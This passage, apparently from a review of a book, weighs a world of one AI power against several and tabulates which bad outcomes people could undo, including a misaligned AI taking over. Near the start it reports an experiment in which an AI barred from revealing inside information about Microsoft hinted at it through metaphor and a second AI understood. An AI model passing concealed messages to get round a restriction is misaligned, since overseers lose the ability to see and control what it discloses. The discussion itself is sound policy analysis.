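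This fits a world of very many AI systems better than a world with two or five leading powers, which could agree to rob everyone else. The checks also require people to understand what AI systems tell each other. The book describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information that was bad news about Microsoft and was not allowed to reveal it. The AI wrote about clouds on the horizon instead, and a second AI understood the hint.

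A more basic difficulty is that people need something to offer. The book relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose a machine costs $1 a day to run and does twice as much as a person in any job. No employer would pay a person more than 50 cents a day. There would still be gains from trade, but nobody could live on that wage, and the machines' owners could outbid people for the land that grows their food.

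Once AI does most of the work, people's bargaining power has to come mainly from what they own and from the rights that governments enforce. Even a small share of a vast economy would be enough to live on. AI systems might respect people's property because they rely on the same property rules among themselves, but a group of powers can also choose to respect only one another's property. For example, at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler taking part. The book suggests that people could strengthen their position with AI assistants and biotechnology, but these would help only if they kept up with AI itself.

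### Which mistakes could people undo?

| Bad outcome | Where it is more likely | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI rules the world | One power | Almost certainly not |
| A dictatorship uses AI to rule the world | One power | Probably not, since no outside power could help |
| A well-meaning world government makes a mistake | One power | Yes, if it still listens to critics |
| Companies or states neglect safety in order to compete | Several powers | Yes, by agreement |
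| People lose their economic and political influence | Either, but probably sooner with several | Early on, yes; later, probably not |
| Dangerous models or weapon designs spread | Several powers | No, although defences may improve |
| AI powers go to war | Several powers | Yes, if enough people survive |

Permanent disasters are possible in both worlds. Those caused by a single power could happen all at once, while several of those that could arise among multiple powers develop slowly enough for people to respond. But people may keep putting off a response until they no longer have the influence to make one.

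Several powers can merge into one later, but a single power would have to consent to its own break-up. Starting with several therefore keeps more options open, provided the period before a merger is not too dangerous. Suppose several powers together run a 1% risk each year of a catastrophe that nobody survives. Humanity's chance of surviving would fall to 10% after about 229 years, matching its chance under a single AGI that was 10% likely to be aligned. If the single AGI were 90% likely to be aligned, the chances would be equal after about ten years.

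Several powers are thus the safer choice while alignment is unreliable, especially if researchers use that time to improve it. Once alignment is reliable, one power might be less likely to destroy humanity than several that could go to war. But an aligned AGI would probably have the aims its developer chose, and if those aims served only the developer, nobody else would be strong enough to change them.
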